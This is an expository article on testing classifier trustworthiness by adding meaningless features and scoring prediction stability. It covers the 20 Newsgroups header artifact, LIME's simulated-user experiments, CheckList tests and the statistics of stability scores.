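# Adding nonsense features to test whether a classifier can be trusted

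## What the test is meant to find out

The nonsense-feature test is meant to measure how far people can trust a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. A tester adds something meaningless to each input, such as a random number or a random web address, and runs the classifier again. The share of predictions that stay the same is the classifier's trust score. The test is easy to run because it needs no access to the inside of the classifier and no new examples with known answers. It is harder to say how much the score is worth, because that depends on the reasoning from "the predictions did not change" to "people can trust this model".

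### Classifiers, features and held-out accuracy

A classifier takes an input and returns a label, such as "spam" for an e-mail or "pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. It works on *features*, the measurable properties that represent the input. For a text, these are often just the words. *Real world datasets*, part of the documentation for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives an example in which 2,034 messages become rows of numbers with 34,118 columns, one for each distinct word. The average message has a non-zero entry in about 159 of those columns.

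Developers don't write the rule that leads from the features to the label. They collect *training data*, examples whose correct labels they already know, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model until its output matches those labels as closely as it can. Developers therefore specify the correct answers, but hardly how the model should reach them. As Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, infinitely many functions fit any given training set perfectly, and developers have only limited control over which one the algorithm finds.

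To check a trained classifier, developers measure its *held-out accuracy*, the share of labelled examples kept out of training that it labels correctly. This exposes a model that has merely memorised its training examples. It is much less effective at exposing a model that has learned a peculiarity of the whole collection, because the held-out examples usually come from the same collection and have the same peculiarity.

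### A classifier that worked from the message headers

The 20 Newsgroups data, a standard collection for testing text classifiers, shows how this happens. It contains about 18,000 posts to 20 online discussion groups, and the classifier's task is to name the group from the text. By default the text includes the header, the lines at the top that give the sender, the sender's organisation and the machine that sent the post (on a line that begins "NNTP-Posting-Host").

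Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, to separate the posts about Christianity from the posts about atheism. Its held-out accuracy was 94%. They then looked at individual predictions with an *explainer*, a method that reports which features mattered for one prediction of a model. Their explainer, LIME, removes words from the input at random, records how the model's output changes, and returns a short list of words with a weight for each. (The experiments in which they evaluated LIME also turned prediction stability into a measure of trust.)

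The words on the list included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class. A rule that answers "atheism" whenever "Posting" appears is therefore almost always right about those examples, even though it uses no word about religion. Deleting the headers did not fix the problem, because the classifier then used the names of prolific posters.

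Ribeiro and colleagues also collected 819 web pages on each of the two subjects to test the classifier on text from elsewhere. It labelled 57.3% of them correctly, where chance would give 50%. They trained a second classifier on the posts after manually removing many of the features that do not generalise. It scored lower than the first on the held-out posts, at 88.6%, but higher on the web pages, at 69.0%. Anyone choosing between the two by held-out accuracy would have picked the worse one. Not all of the first classifier's drop of nearly 37 points is due to the headers, since web pages differ from newsgroup posts in other ways and the second classifier also lost almost 20 points. But without the headers, it is hard to explain why the ranking reversed.

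The effect does not depend on one type of model. scikit-learn reports F-scores for a naive Bayes classifier on four of the groups. The F-score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of posts assigned to a group that belong there with the share of that group's posts that the classifier finds. The score is 0.882 with headers, signatures and quoted replies in place, 0.773 when they are stripped from the test posts alone, and 0.770 when they are stripped from the training posts too. A classifier of this type trained without this material does no better on the content, so the drop is not only due to its absence from the test posts. In another worked example from scikit-learn, *Classification of text documents using sparse features*, the five most influential words for the atheism group include "keith" and "caltech", which comes from e-mail addresses in quoted messages.

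Held-out accuracy can favour such features as well as overlook them. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off for a class of regression models, which implies that learning a misleading correlation can improve performance on data that resemble the training data. A developer who tunes a model for that performance may therefore make it rely more on the headers.

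### Reliance, and three kinds of suspect feature

A model *relies* on a feature if changing only that feature, to another value it can take, can change the model's output. In symbols, a model *f* relies on feature *j* if *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x′*) for some pair of possible inputs *x* and *x′* that differ only in *j*. Reliance describes how the model behaves and is not necessarily a flaw. For example, a good topic classifier relies on the word "orbit".

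A *spurious feature* predicts the label in the training data for a reason that may not hold where people use the model. "Posting" is one example, and Bell and Wang describe another from a study of pneumonia detection on chest X-rays from three American hospitals. Technicians lay a metal token on the patient, which appears in the corner of the image, and its position varies slightly between hospitals. The model learned to detect the token and used it to predict how common the disease was.

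Statisticians use "spurious" more broadly, for any correlation that is not causal. In this sense, the range of the tides is a spurious predictor of how bright the night is, because the moon drives both, but the prediction is reliable. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a set of test images for this problem, also acknowledges that spurious features are not always harmful, since people too use context to recognize what they see. Researchers disagree about how broadly to define the word. The narrower sense is more useful here because it picks out the features that are likely to make a model fail outside the laboratory.

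An *untrustworthy feature* is one that a person has decided a model should not use, whether or not it predicts the label. For example, a lender may forbid its credit model to use an applicant's religion, even if religion predicts repayment everywhere the lender does business. Religion is then untrustworthy without being spurious. Conversely, "caltech" was always a spurious feature of the newsgroup data, but it became untrustworthy only when somebody noticed it and objected.

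A *nonsense feature* is an input feature that the tester adds and that carries no information about the correct label, such as a column of random numbers. The tester knows the feature is irrelevant because of how it was generated, but it can still correlate with the label in a particular sample. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) warns that when there are very many variables, some unrelated ones will correlate strongly in a sample by chance. With 100 examples, a single random column will typically have a correlation of about 0.1 with the label, positive or negative. Among 1,000 such columns, the largest will usually exceed 0.3. A learning algorithm trained on those columns cannot distinguish this chance correlation from a real one.

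Leaving such accidents aside, the header predicts the label and the random number doesn't. Using the header reduces the model's error on the training data, so training pushes the model towards it. A model could therefore easily ignore the number and still depend heavily on the header.

### The inference from stability to trust

The reasoning behind the test has three steps:

1. A sound model should ignore meaningless input.
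2. This model's predictions did not change when a tester added meaningless input.
3. So people can trust this model.

The first step is a reasonable standard for models to meet, and the second is a measurement. The tester runs the model on each test input with and without the addition, then calculates the *prediction-stability score*, the share of inputs whose predicted label is the same both times. If 970 labels out of 1,000 stay the same, the score is 0.97, and the other 30 are *flips*. Testers don't need the correct labels to calculate the score, and two testers who use the same model, inputs and additions will get the same result.

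The third step does not follow from the other two. They establish that sound models have a certain property and that this model has it, or nearly has it, but not how many unsound models also have it. If a classifier sorts newsgroup posts only by their headers, and a tester appends a random number to the body of every post, no label changes. The classifier gets a perfect score of 1 but is still useless on web pages.

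Inserting irrelevant words into a text can expose a fault that replacing words with synonyms misses. In *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*, Nguyen Tung, Cho and colleagues (2024) examined a classifier that labels Amazon reviews as positive or negative. It labelled one negative review correctly and with high confidence, but according to LIME the words that counted most were "back", "the", "anything" and "through". When they replaced words in the review with synonyms, both by hand and with an automated attack tool, the label did not change. But when they deleted some of the four words, the label changed to positive. When they inserted "back", "through" and "anything" into a positive review without altering its meaning, its label changed to negative.

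A tester has to make at least two further assumptions to get from the second step to the third. The first is that a model's response to the nonsense features indicates how it responds to the spurious and untrustworthy features that were already in the data. The header example gives some reason to doubt this, because training treats the two kinds of feature so differently. The second is that a model that avoids bad features will also work well enough for its intended purpose, but a model may use only acceptable words and still use them badly.

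### Three meanings of trust

"Trust" in the third step can mean a person's attitude, a property of one prediction, or a property of a whole model. Evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reports that philosophers and psychologists agree that trust is an attitude one party has towards another, while trustworthiness is a property of the trusted party. Both depend on context, so a person may trust the same thing for one task and distrust it for another. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, add that this sort of trust requires risk. For example, a loan officer trusts a credit-scoring model only if a wrong score could have bad consequences and the officer knows it. People can also mistakenly trust an untrustworthy system. A stability score doesn't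 measure trust, because it is calculated without any information about people's attitudes.

Another question is whether a user should rely on a particular prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. Researchers have set different standards for trusting a single prediction. Nguyen Tung and colleagues require it to be correct and to rest on plausible reasons. *To Trust or Not to Trust a Regressor* (de Bie, Lucic and Haned, 2021) separates trustworthiness from correctness. It counts a prediction as trustworthy if it fits the outcomes of similar cases in the training data, which a user can check without knowing the right answer. The idea comes from *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018), which proposed a "trust score" that doesn't involve adding nonsense features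 but measures how well a classifier agrees, on a given input, with a second classifier built on the nearest training examples.

Some of a model's predictions can deserve trust even when the model as a whole does not. Nguyen Tung and colleagues caution that a model is not trustworthy merely because most of the predictions that someone has looked at are. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that does no better than chance overall on a two-way choice but is more accurate for some groups of people than for others. A user who knows this pattern can rely on its predictions for the favourable groups and disregard the rest, although few would call the model trustworthy in general.

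The prediction-stability score is the share of a model's predictions on one set of inputs that stay the same when nonsense features are added. Anyone who reads it as a trust score is using it to judge the model, and usually to advise people on whether to trust it. Jacovi and colleagues argue that any claim about trust in an AI system should state its "contract", meaning the behaviour the person is counting on. A stability score directly tests a narrow contract, that the labels will stay the same when this kind of meaningless material appears in this kind of input. Someone who wants to sort web pages into Christian and atheist ones needs a different contract, that the labels are right on pages without newsgroup headers.

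## How nonsense features are added and how stability is scored

The nonsense-feature test takes only a few steps. Most of the difficulty is in choosing which features to add and deciding what counts as a change.

### The procedure

Write *f* for the classifier, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ for the test inputs and *z* for the nonsense features. The test then runs as follows:

1. Choose the classifier and *n* test inputs of the kind it will meet in use.
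2. Run *f* on every input and record the labels.
3. Draw nonsense features *z*ᵢ for each input *x*ᵢ from a random source that has no access to the correct labels.
4. Add *z*ᵢ to *x*ᵢ and leave the rest of the input as it was.
5. Run *f* again and record the new labels.
6. Count the flips.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with fresh nonsense, for *K* draws in all.

The prediction-stability score for one draw is

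*S* = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*f*(*x*ᵢ) = *f*(*x*ᵢ with *z*ᵢ added)]

where the sum runs over all *n* inputs, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The sum therefore counts the unchanged labels. After *K* draws the tester has *K* such scores and usually reports their average, (*S*₁ + … + *S*ₖ)/*K*.

Step 3 uses different nonsense for each input. If the tester appends the same random web address to all 1,000 inputs, the score measures the response to that one address, which may happen to contain a string that affects the model's output.

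Step 2 assumes that the classifier always gives the same label to the same input, but some classifiers don't. A language model that picks at random among likely answers may label a message "spam" on one run and "not spam" on the next. In that case, the tester should run the unaltered inputs twice for comparison. If 2% of labels change with nothing added and 3% change with nonsense added, the nonsense accounts for only about one percentage point. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of testing language models, advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to reduce noise, because this also alters the behaviour under study.

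In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran a test of this kind on five sentiment classifiers, which label a text as positive, negative or neutral. Three were commercial services, and two were research models, BERT and RoBERTa, which the team had trained further on film reviews. The team added randomly generated web addresses and Twitter handles to tweets about airlines. For example, they added "@pi9QDK" to the end of "@JetBlue that selfie was extreme." The share of predictions that failed the test was 24.8% for Amazon's service, 13.4% for Google's, 9.6% for Microsoft's, 11.4% for BERT and 7.4% for RoBERTa. The commercial results are more informative because the companies listed social media as a use for their services, and random handles and shortened addresses look like ordinary material on Twitter.

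The test is part of a toolkit called CheckList. It worked even though the tweets had no labels and the testers could access the commercial models only through a paid interface.

### What the form of the input allows

Text can be any length, so a tester can append a web address to the input of an already trained model. Whether the address reaches the model depends on how the software turns text into features. A classifier with one column for each word in its training data, like the newsgroup classifiers, has no column for a string that never occurred there, so the software drops it. The label then cannot change, and the score is 1 regardless of the model's quality. An added word can still affect models that represent text differently. The LIME experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues included a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) that used the average of the numerical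 vectors for a review's words. One extra word with its own vector shifts every feature slightly, and shifts them more in a short review than in a long one.

BERT and RoBERTa split unfamiliar strings into fragments that are in their vocabulary, so a random handle normally reaches the model. But these models accept only a limited length of text, and software often cuts off the end of a longer text, where the tester may have put the nonsense. Before interpreting a perfect score, a tester should confirm that the nonsense is still in the model's input.

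An image model usually takes a fixed grid of pixels, so a tester adds a nonsense feature by overwriting some of them, for example with a small coloured square in one corner. The trained model can still process the altered image. The tester should place the square where the image shows nothing relevant, because otherwise a flip in the prediction may be due to what the square hides.

Nonsense features are hardest to add to tabular data. A credit model trained on 20 columns has no weight or decision-tree branch for a twenty-first. If a row has an extra column, the software either raises an error or ignores the extra value. The tester must therefore add nonsense columns before training, and so tests a new model instead of the one the lender already uses. Alternatively, the tester can keep the 20 columns and change the values in them.

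### Four designs

Researchers have used artificial or suspect features in four ways, and each suits a different question.

| Design | What the tester does | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Test-time injection | Adds nonsense features to the inputs of a trained model | Does meaningless material change this model's predictions? |
| Training-time injection | Adds nonsense features before training, then varies or removes them at test time | Does this way of training produce a model that relies on noise? |
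| Planted correlation | Adds artificial features that predict the label in the training data but not in the test data | Does the model learn a misleading feature when it helps in training? |
| Removal test | Deletes features that someone has named as untrustworthy | Does this prediction depend on those features? |

The tweet experiment is a test-time injection. Its main advantage is that it examines the same model that people will use. However, nothing in training required the model to learn about the added material, so any response to it is a side effect of what the model learned from other text.

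In *GraphLIME*, Huang, Yamada and colleagues (2020) used training-time injection on two collections of scientific publications. Each publication had a fixed-length list of features that recorded its words, with 1,433 features in one collection and 500 in the other. The researchers added ten "noisy" features to every list and then trained graph neural networks, which also use the links between publications, to more than 80% accuracy on test data. They wanted to see how often explainers named the ten features, so they did not calculate a stability score. A tester could calculate one here by redrawing the ten values for each test publication and counting how many predictions change. Redrawing the values is safer than deleting them because it keeps them in the range used in training, whereas a blank or a zero may be unusual.

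A training-time score reflects the learning method and the amount of data as well as the model. Each time the tester trains the model with fresh columns, different ones will match the labels by chance. The tester therefore needs several training runs to learn how prone the method is to relying on such matches, and each run takes as much computation as training the original model. The result applies to the lender's existing model only to the extent that the same method, applied to the same data, would treat the real columns similarly.

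A model also gains very little in training from using random columns, but it gains more if the added features are correlated with the class. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features to data on product reviews. In the training and validation data (the labelled examples they used to compare models), each feature appeared in 10% of the examples of one class and 20% of the other. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of both. If the classes are equal in size, two-thirds of the training examples with a given feature belong to the class where it is more common. In the test data, the feature is unrelated to the class. Learning the pattern therefore raises a model's accuracy in validation and lowers it in testing.

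This design comes closest to the newsgroup headers, because the planted feature is useful during training for a reason that later disappears. The tester still has to choose how strongly the feature predicts the label. A feature that is right two times out of three is a much weaker clue than "Posting", which was nearly always right, and a model that ignores a weak planted feature might still rely on a strong one. Planted features are also not strictly nonsense features, because they carry information about the label in the training data.

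The removal test takes away features that were in the data from the start instead of adding new ones. In the LIME experiments the testers picked 25% of the features at random and declared them untrustworthy, and Huang and colleagues did the same with 30%. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if it changed once those features were gone. A tester can delete words from a text without retraining the model, but removing an applicant's age from a table means replacing it with another value, such as the average age, and the result can depend on which value is used. Of the four designs, the removal test is the only one that works directly on features the model could have learned to use in the real data, and the only one that requires a list of those features before it can begin.

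### Label agreement and its alternatives

The formula for *S* compares labels, but most classifiers calculate a probability first and then convert it to a label, usually with a cut-off of 0.5 when there are two labels. Suppose a filter gives a message a 0.95 probability of being spam, and adding a random web address to the end lowers this to 0.55. The label is "spam" both times, so the message counts as stable. Another message may go from 0.52 to 0.49 and count as a flip, although its probability has hardly changed.

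A tester can instead score stability by the change in probability, for example as 1 minus the size of the change. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues combined the two approaches by counting a prediction as a failure only if the label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1. The table applies all three rules to the two messages and to a third, whose probability falls from 0.70 to 0.30.

| Probability of spam, before and after | Label agreement | Combined rule | 1 minus change in probability |
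|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.55 | Stable | Pass | 0.60 |
| 0.52 to 0.49 | Flip | Pass | 0.97 |
| 0.70 to 0.30 | Flip | Fail | 0.60 |
| Score over the three messages | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

The combined rule is never stricter than label agreement, because every failure under it is also a label flip. Amazon's service failed on 24.8% of the tweets, so its prediction-stability score on them was at most 0.752. The leniency made sense for the testers' BERT and RoBERTa models, which had learned only "positive" and "negative". The testers treated any probability of "positive" between one third and two thirds as "neutral", so under label agreement a shift from 0.66 to 0.67 would have counted as a failure only because of where they had drawn the boundary. But the first message in the table still passes the combined rule, despite a drop of 0.40.

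Scoring the probability reveals that drop, but it has drawbacks. Some services may return labels without probabilities, so the tester can only count label flips. Even when probabilities are available, equal changes in them may not be equally important. A fall from 0.999 to 0.990 is only 0.009, but it cuts the odds from 999:1 to 99:1. Many models give nearly all their predictions a probability close to 0 or 1, and for them a small average change in probability can conceal large changes in the odds. If the program using the model acts only on the label, for example by moving mail to a spam folder, a flip is what the user will notice. Reporting both scores is sensible when both are available.

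The tester also has to decide how to combine several draws. The average score is the chance that a randomly chosen input keeps its label under a random piece of nonsense. The stricter worst-draw score counts an input as stable only if its label survives all *K* draws. Two classifiers with the same average can have very different worst-draw scores. Suppose classifier A's labels flip on 40% of draws for a tenth of inputs and never flip for the rest, while classifier B's labels flip on 4% of draws for every input. Both average 0.96. After 20 draws, nearly all the inputs in A's unstable tenth have flipped at least once, so its worst-draw score is about 0.90. B's is 0.96^20, or about 0.44.

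The worst-draw score suits someone who fears that senders will try many random additions until a message gets past the filter, while the average suits someone worried about occasional stray characters. The worst-draw score can only stay level or fall as the number of draws, *K*, grows, so it can't be interpreted unless the tester also reports *K*.

### A variant that perturbs existing features

A recent example of scoring by probability comes from work on explainers. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, proposed an index called CIES, which measures how far an explanation of a prediction changes when small errors enter the data. They saw that a high CIES might simply mean that the model's output had barely moved, so they needed a separate measure of prediction stability to compare it with. For an input *x* they defined this as

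PredStab(*x*) = 1 − (1/*K*) Σ |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*ₖ)|

where *f* now stands for the predicted probability, and *x′*₁ to *x′*ₖ are *K* slightly altered copies of *x*. It is therefore 1 minus the average change in probability, the quantity in the last column of the table above, taken over many draws. No label enters the calculation.

Văduva and colleagues made the copies by adding random noise to each existing numerical feature, with a standard deviation of 3% of the feature's own value. They added no new features and left categories such as loan purpose unchanged. For an income of 40,000, the standard deviation would be 1,200, but the amounts in the original units will differ because their algorithm rescales the features before adding the noise. They chose 3% to imitate rounding, late reports and imprecise measurement. They made 20 copies of each of 100 test inputs, for four types of tree-based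 model and three business datasets, on customers who leave, credit risk and staff turnover.

The method uses only existing columns, so it works on a trained table model without retraining, which neither form of artificial column allows. However, it gives the tester a less clear standard. A model should ignore a random number, but income is a proper basis for a credit decision, and an applicant close to the limit may deserve a different answer if their income is 3% lower. A sound model's PredStab should therefore be fairly high, but nobody can say exactly how high.

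The noise also changes only numerical features, which make up 7 of the 20 features in the credit data. A credit model that decided every case by the applicant's religion, which is not numerical, would therefore have a PredStab of exactly 1.

Văduva and colleagues use PredStab to find out how much of CIES it accounts for, not as a trust score. They ranked the 100 inputs on both measures and correlated the ranks. The average correlation was 0.72 for random forests and between 0.33 and 0.44 for the other three model types, which build their trees one after another to correct earlier errors. Random forests therefore tended to have stable explanations on the same inputs where their predictions were stable. This link was much weaker for the other three types, whose explanations changed on many inputs even though the predicted probability barely moved. Văduva and colleagues interpret the variance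 that the two measures don't share, 80% to 89% for those three types, as information that prediction stability would miss, though some of it may be noise in the two measurements.

The stability score also depends on the size of the perturbation. When the noise rose from 1% to 10% on one of the data sets, CIES fell from 0.979 to 0.920 for the random forest and from 0.882 to 0.761 for the least stable model, though the order of the models stayed the same. Likewise, with nonsense features, a score of 0.96 after adding one random web address to each message is not comparable with a score of 0.96 after adding fifty.

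### Sampling error

A stability score comes from a sample of inputs, and another sample would give a slightly different score. Miller treats test questions as random draws from a larger population, and the same reasoning suits the inputs here. When each of *n* inputs scores 1 or 0, the standard error of their average, *S*, is √(*S*(1 − *S*)/*n*), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. If 960 of 1,000 predictions stay the same, *S* is 0.96, the standard error is 0.0062 and the interval is 0.96 ± 0.012, or roughly 0.948 to 0.972. The interval covers only random sampling variation within one source of inputs, so one calculated from newsgroup posts does not extend to web pages.

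The formula breaks down at a perfect score, where it gives a standard error of zero. A tester who sees no flips in 300 inputs can instead calculate how high the true flip rate could plausibly be. If the rate is *p*, the chance of no flips is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.01, so the true rate could still be about 1%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3/*n* for *n* inputs, so with no flips in 30 inputs, the rate could still be nearly 10%.

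It is usually easier to draw more nonsense than to collect more inputs, but extra draws are a poor substitute. Miller splits the variance of an average score into a part that comes from which questions are in the sample and a part that comes from randomness in the answers to each. In a stability test the corresponding parts are which inputs the tester has and which nonsense each one receives. If *q*ᵢ is the chance that a draw flips input *i*, then

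variance of the average score = (Var(*q*) + E[*q*(1 − *q*)]/*K*)/*n*

where Var(*q*) is the variance of the flip chances across inputs and E[…] is the mean over inputs. More draws shrink only the second term. More inputs shrink both.

For classifier A, which has a fragile tenth, Var(*q*) is 0.0144 and E[*q*(1 − *q*)] is 0.024. Suppose the tester is limited to 2,000 altered predictions. The 95% interval is about ±0.024 with 100 inputs and 20 draws each, but about ±0.009 with 2,000 inputs and one draw each. After 20 draws per input, the tester knows quite precisely which of the 100 inputs are fragile, but has learned little about whether a tenth of all inputs are, because the sample might easily contain 6 or 14 fragile ones. The two plans would be equally good only if every input had the same chance of flipping, as for classifier B.

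Treating all 2,000 results from the first plan as independent would also give ±0.009, making the score look nearly three times as precise as it is. Averaging the draws for each input first, then calculating the standard error from the 100 averages, avoids this error. Miller warns against the same mistake when pooling repeated answers to one question.

Inputs can also resemble each other. Ten posts by one author may share a signature and all flip together, in which case they provide little more information than one post would. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping made the standard error about three times as large. A tester with grouped inputs should either make the same correction or keep one input from each group.

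Small differences between classifiers' scores also need careful interpretation. If one classifier scores 0.96 and another 0.95 on 1,000 inputs each, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±0.018 when they are tested on separate inputs. Miller recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference question by question, which narrows the interval more when the models tend to get the same questions wrong. With the same inputs, the same nonsense features and a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of results, the interval is about ±0.013, which is still too wide to tell which classifier is more stable.

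## The experiments that turned stability into a measure of trust

The use of prediction stability as a sign of trustworthiness goes back to the experiments with which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016. They wanted to know whether explanations help people decide which predictions to act on and which classifier to deploy. Their main comparison covered four explainers, four classifiers, two sets of 400 test reviews and 100 repetitions. This required 1.28 million judgements, far too many for human participants, so they used a short program to simulate the user. To score the program's decisions, they built a *trustworthiness oracle*, a rule that uses stability to label each prediction trustworthy or not.

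### Four explainers and a first check

The experiments used 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, each labelled positive or negative. In each set, 1,600 reviews were for training and 400 for testing. Three of the four classifiers worked directly from the words in a review: a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for every word; a nearest-neighbours classifier, which copies the label of similar training reviews; and a support vector machine. The fourth was the random forest that used averaged word vectors.

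Each explainer returned up to ten words for a prediction:

- LIME fitted a simple linear model to the classifier's output on 15,000 altered copies of the review, giving more weight to copies close to the original.
- Parzen, an older method, fitted one smooth approximation to the whole classifier and picked the words to which the predicted probability responded most steeply.
- The greedy explainer removed the word that contributed most to the predicted class, then the next, until the label flipped or ten words were gone.
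- The random explainer picked ten words by chance.

Ribeiro and colleagues first checked whether the explainers identify the words a model uses. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any review, so the correct words could be read directly from the model. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on both datasets. The greedy explainer did about as well as Parzen on logistic regression but much worse on decision trees, where removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction.

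This check takes its correct answers from inside the model and doesn't involve stability. It is good evidence that LIME's lists match what a classifier does, but only for classifiers simple enough to read. For the others, the researchers needed a different source of correct answers.

### Judging one prediction at a time

That key was the removal test, with a random 25% of the features named untrustworthy. The team assumed that users would recognise these features. If *U* is the set of them, the oracle labels the prediction for a review *x* as follows:

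- trustworthy if *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* without *U*)
- untrustworthy if the two labels differ.

The share of test reviews that the oracle labels trustworthy is therefore a prediction-stability score for the classifier.

The simulated user sees only the explanation, not the oracle's labels, and discounts the untrustworthy words in it without running the classifier again. Suppose LIME's linear model puts the probability that a review is positive at 0.70, with 0.13 of that due to "paperback" and 0.12 due to "Tuesday". If both words are untrustworthy, the user subtracts 0.25 and distrusts the prediction, because the remaining 0.45 would make it negative. If only "Tuesday" is untrustworthy, 0.58 remains and the user trusts the prediction. The same rule applied to Parzen explanations.

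The greedy and random explainers list words without measuring how much each contributes, so the user could not subtract the contribution of untrustworthy words. For these two explainers, the user instead distrusted any prediction whose explanation included an untrustworthy word.

Ribeiro and colleagues scored the user's decisions against the oracle's labels using F1. Precision is the share of the user's trusted predictions that the oracle also labelled trustworthy. Recall is the share of the oracle's trustworthy predictions that the user trusted. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The table gives the average F1 over 100 runs, in per cent.

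| Reviews and classifier | Random | Greedy | Parzen | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, logistic regression | 14.6 | 53.7 | 84.0 | 96.6 |
| Books, nearest neighbours | 14.8 | 47.4 | 87.6 | 94.5 |
| Books, random forest | 14.7 | 45.0 | 94.3 | 96.2 |
| Books, support vector machine | 14.7 | 53.3 | 92.3 | 96.7 |
| DVDs, logistic regression | 14.2 | 52.4 | 87.0 | 96.6 |
| DVDs, nearest neighbours | 14.3 | 58.1 | 81.7 | 91.8 |
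| DVDs, random forest | 14.5 | 46.6 | 94.2 | 96.1 |
| DVDs, support vector machine | 14.4 | 55.1 | 87.3 | 95.6 |

LIME comes first in every row, and the team reports that all the differences are statistically significant. The size of its lead over the random and greedy explainers is less informative, because the stricter rule lowers their scores. This effect accounts for most of the random explainer's low score. Ten randomly chosen words have about a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of avoiding every untrustworthy feature, so the user distrusts about 94% of predictions whatever the classifier does. Even if every trusted prediction deserved trust, F1 would be only about 11%.

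Parzen is the fairer comparison because the user treated it the same way as LIME. On the random forests, LIME scored only about two points higher than Parzen.

The comparison omits a further baseline, a user who ignores the explanations and trusts every prediction. If a share *p* of the predictions stay the same when *U* is removed, this user has a precision of *p* and a recall of 1, and therefore an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*). This F1 is 89% when *p* is 0.8, 95% when *p* is 0.9, and equal to LIME's best result when *p* is about 0.94. Ribeiro and colleagues do not report *p*, so the table doesn't show how much of LIME's 92% to 97% a user could get without reading any explanation.

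### A high F1 for an unsound classifier

Every score in the table rates an explainer. The explainer has to describe the classifier's behaviour, and stability determines whether the description counts as right. An explainer can therefore get a perfect score for accurately describing bad behaviour.

Take two imaginary classifiers, each with 400 test predictions. The first leans heavily on untrustworthy features and the second hardly at all.

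| | Unstable classifier | Stable classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that survive the removal | 100 | 380 |
| Prediction-stability score | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Predictions the simulated user trusts | 100 | 200 |
| Trusted predictions that survive | 96 | 195 |
| F1 | 96% | 67% |

The explainer gets an F1 of 96% on the classifier that changes three-quarters of its labels when the untrustworthy features are removed, because the user correctly distrusts nearly all of those predictions. On the stable classifier, the explainer leads the user to distrust too many predictions, and recall falls to about half. Anyone who used F1 to decide which classifier to trust would therefore choose the unstable one.

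The same caution applies to the real results. On the DVD reviews, LIME scored 95.6% for the support vector machine and 91.8% for nearest neighbours, which means that its linear models predicted the support vector machine's flips better than those of nearest neighbours. The scores don't measure how often either classifier flipped or how well it classified DVD reviews.

The oracle also does not use the correct labels. If a classifier classifies a positive review as negative, and still does so after the untrustworthy words are removed, the oracle counts that prediction as trustworthy.

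### Choosing between two classifiers

In their second simulated experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues used stability to score a whole model. The ten features they planted predicted the class in the training and validation reviews but not in the test reviews. They set aside 20% of the original 1,600 training reviews for validation.

One such feature, present in 20% of one class and 10% of the other, is a weak clue, but ten together are useful. If they are independent and all more common in the same class, a classifier that uses only these features can guess that class whenever at least two are present. It would be right about 68% of the time in validation and 50% of the time in the test.

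The team then trained pairs of random forests, with 30 trees each, until it found pairs whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other and whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%. One review is about 0.3% of the 320 validation reviews, so both forests had to classify the same number correctly. On the 400 test reviews, one had to beat the other by at least 20. A developer who looked only at validation accuracy could do no better than guess which forest was better.

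The simulated user had to find the better forest from a limited number of explanations, *B*, for each. It went through these steps:

1. Look at the explanations of *B* validation reviews.
2. Mark as untrustworthy every artificial feature that appears in them.
3. Work out, by the rule of the first experiment, how many of all the validation predictions deserve trust when only the marked features are untrustworthy.
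4. Choose the forest with fewer untrustworthy predictions.

The choice was correct if that forest also had the higher test accuracy.

The choice of reviews matters in step 2 because an artificial feature is counted only if it appears in an explanation the user sees. Ribeiro and colleagues compared random selection with a method called submodular pick. It uses the explanations of all the reviews to give each feature *j* an importance *I*ⱼ = √(Σ|*w*ᵢⱼ|), where *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight of feature *j* in the explanation of review *i*. It then adds reviews one by one, always taking the one whose explanation contributes the most importance from features not yet covered. Finding the best selection would take too long, but this method is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

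Across 800 runs, LIME led to more correct choices than the greedy explainer with both methods of selecting reviews. LIME with submodular pick did best, and its advantage over LIME with random selection was largest when the user saw only a few explanations. Parzen was only slightly better than chance, although it had come second in the first experiment with F1 scores of 82% to 94%. An explainer can evidently agree with the oracle on most single predictions and still help little in choosing a model.

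This experiment comes closer than the first to testing the inference from stability to trust. The better forest is the one with higher accuracy on reviews where the planted pattern no longer holds, and that accuracy does not depend on the stability rule. If counting the predictions that marked features can overturn identifies the better forest more often than chance, the count carries some information about how well a classifier will generalise. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that these trust assessments are good indicators of generalisation.

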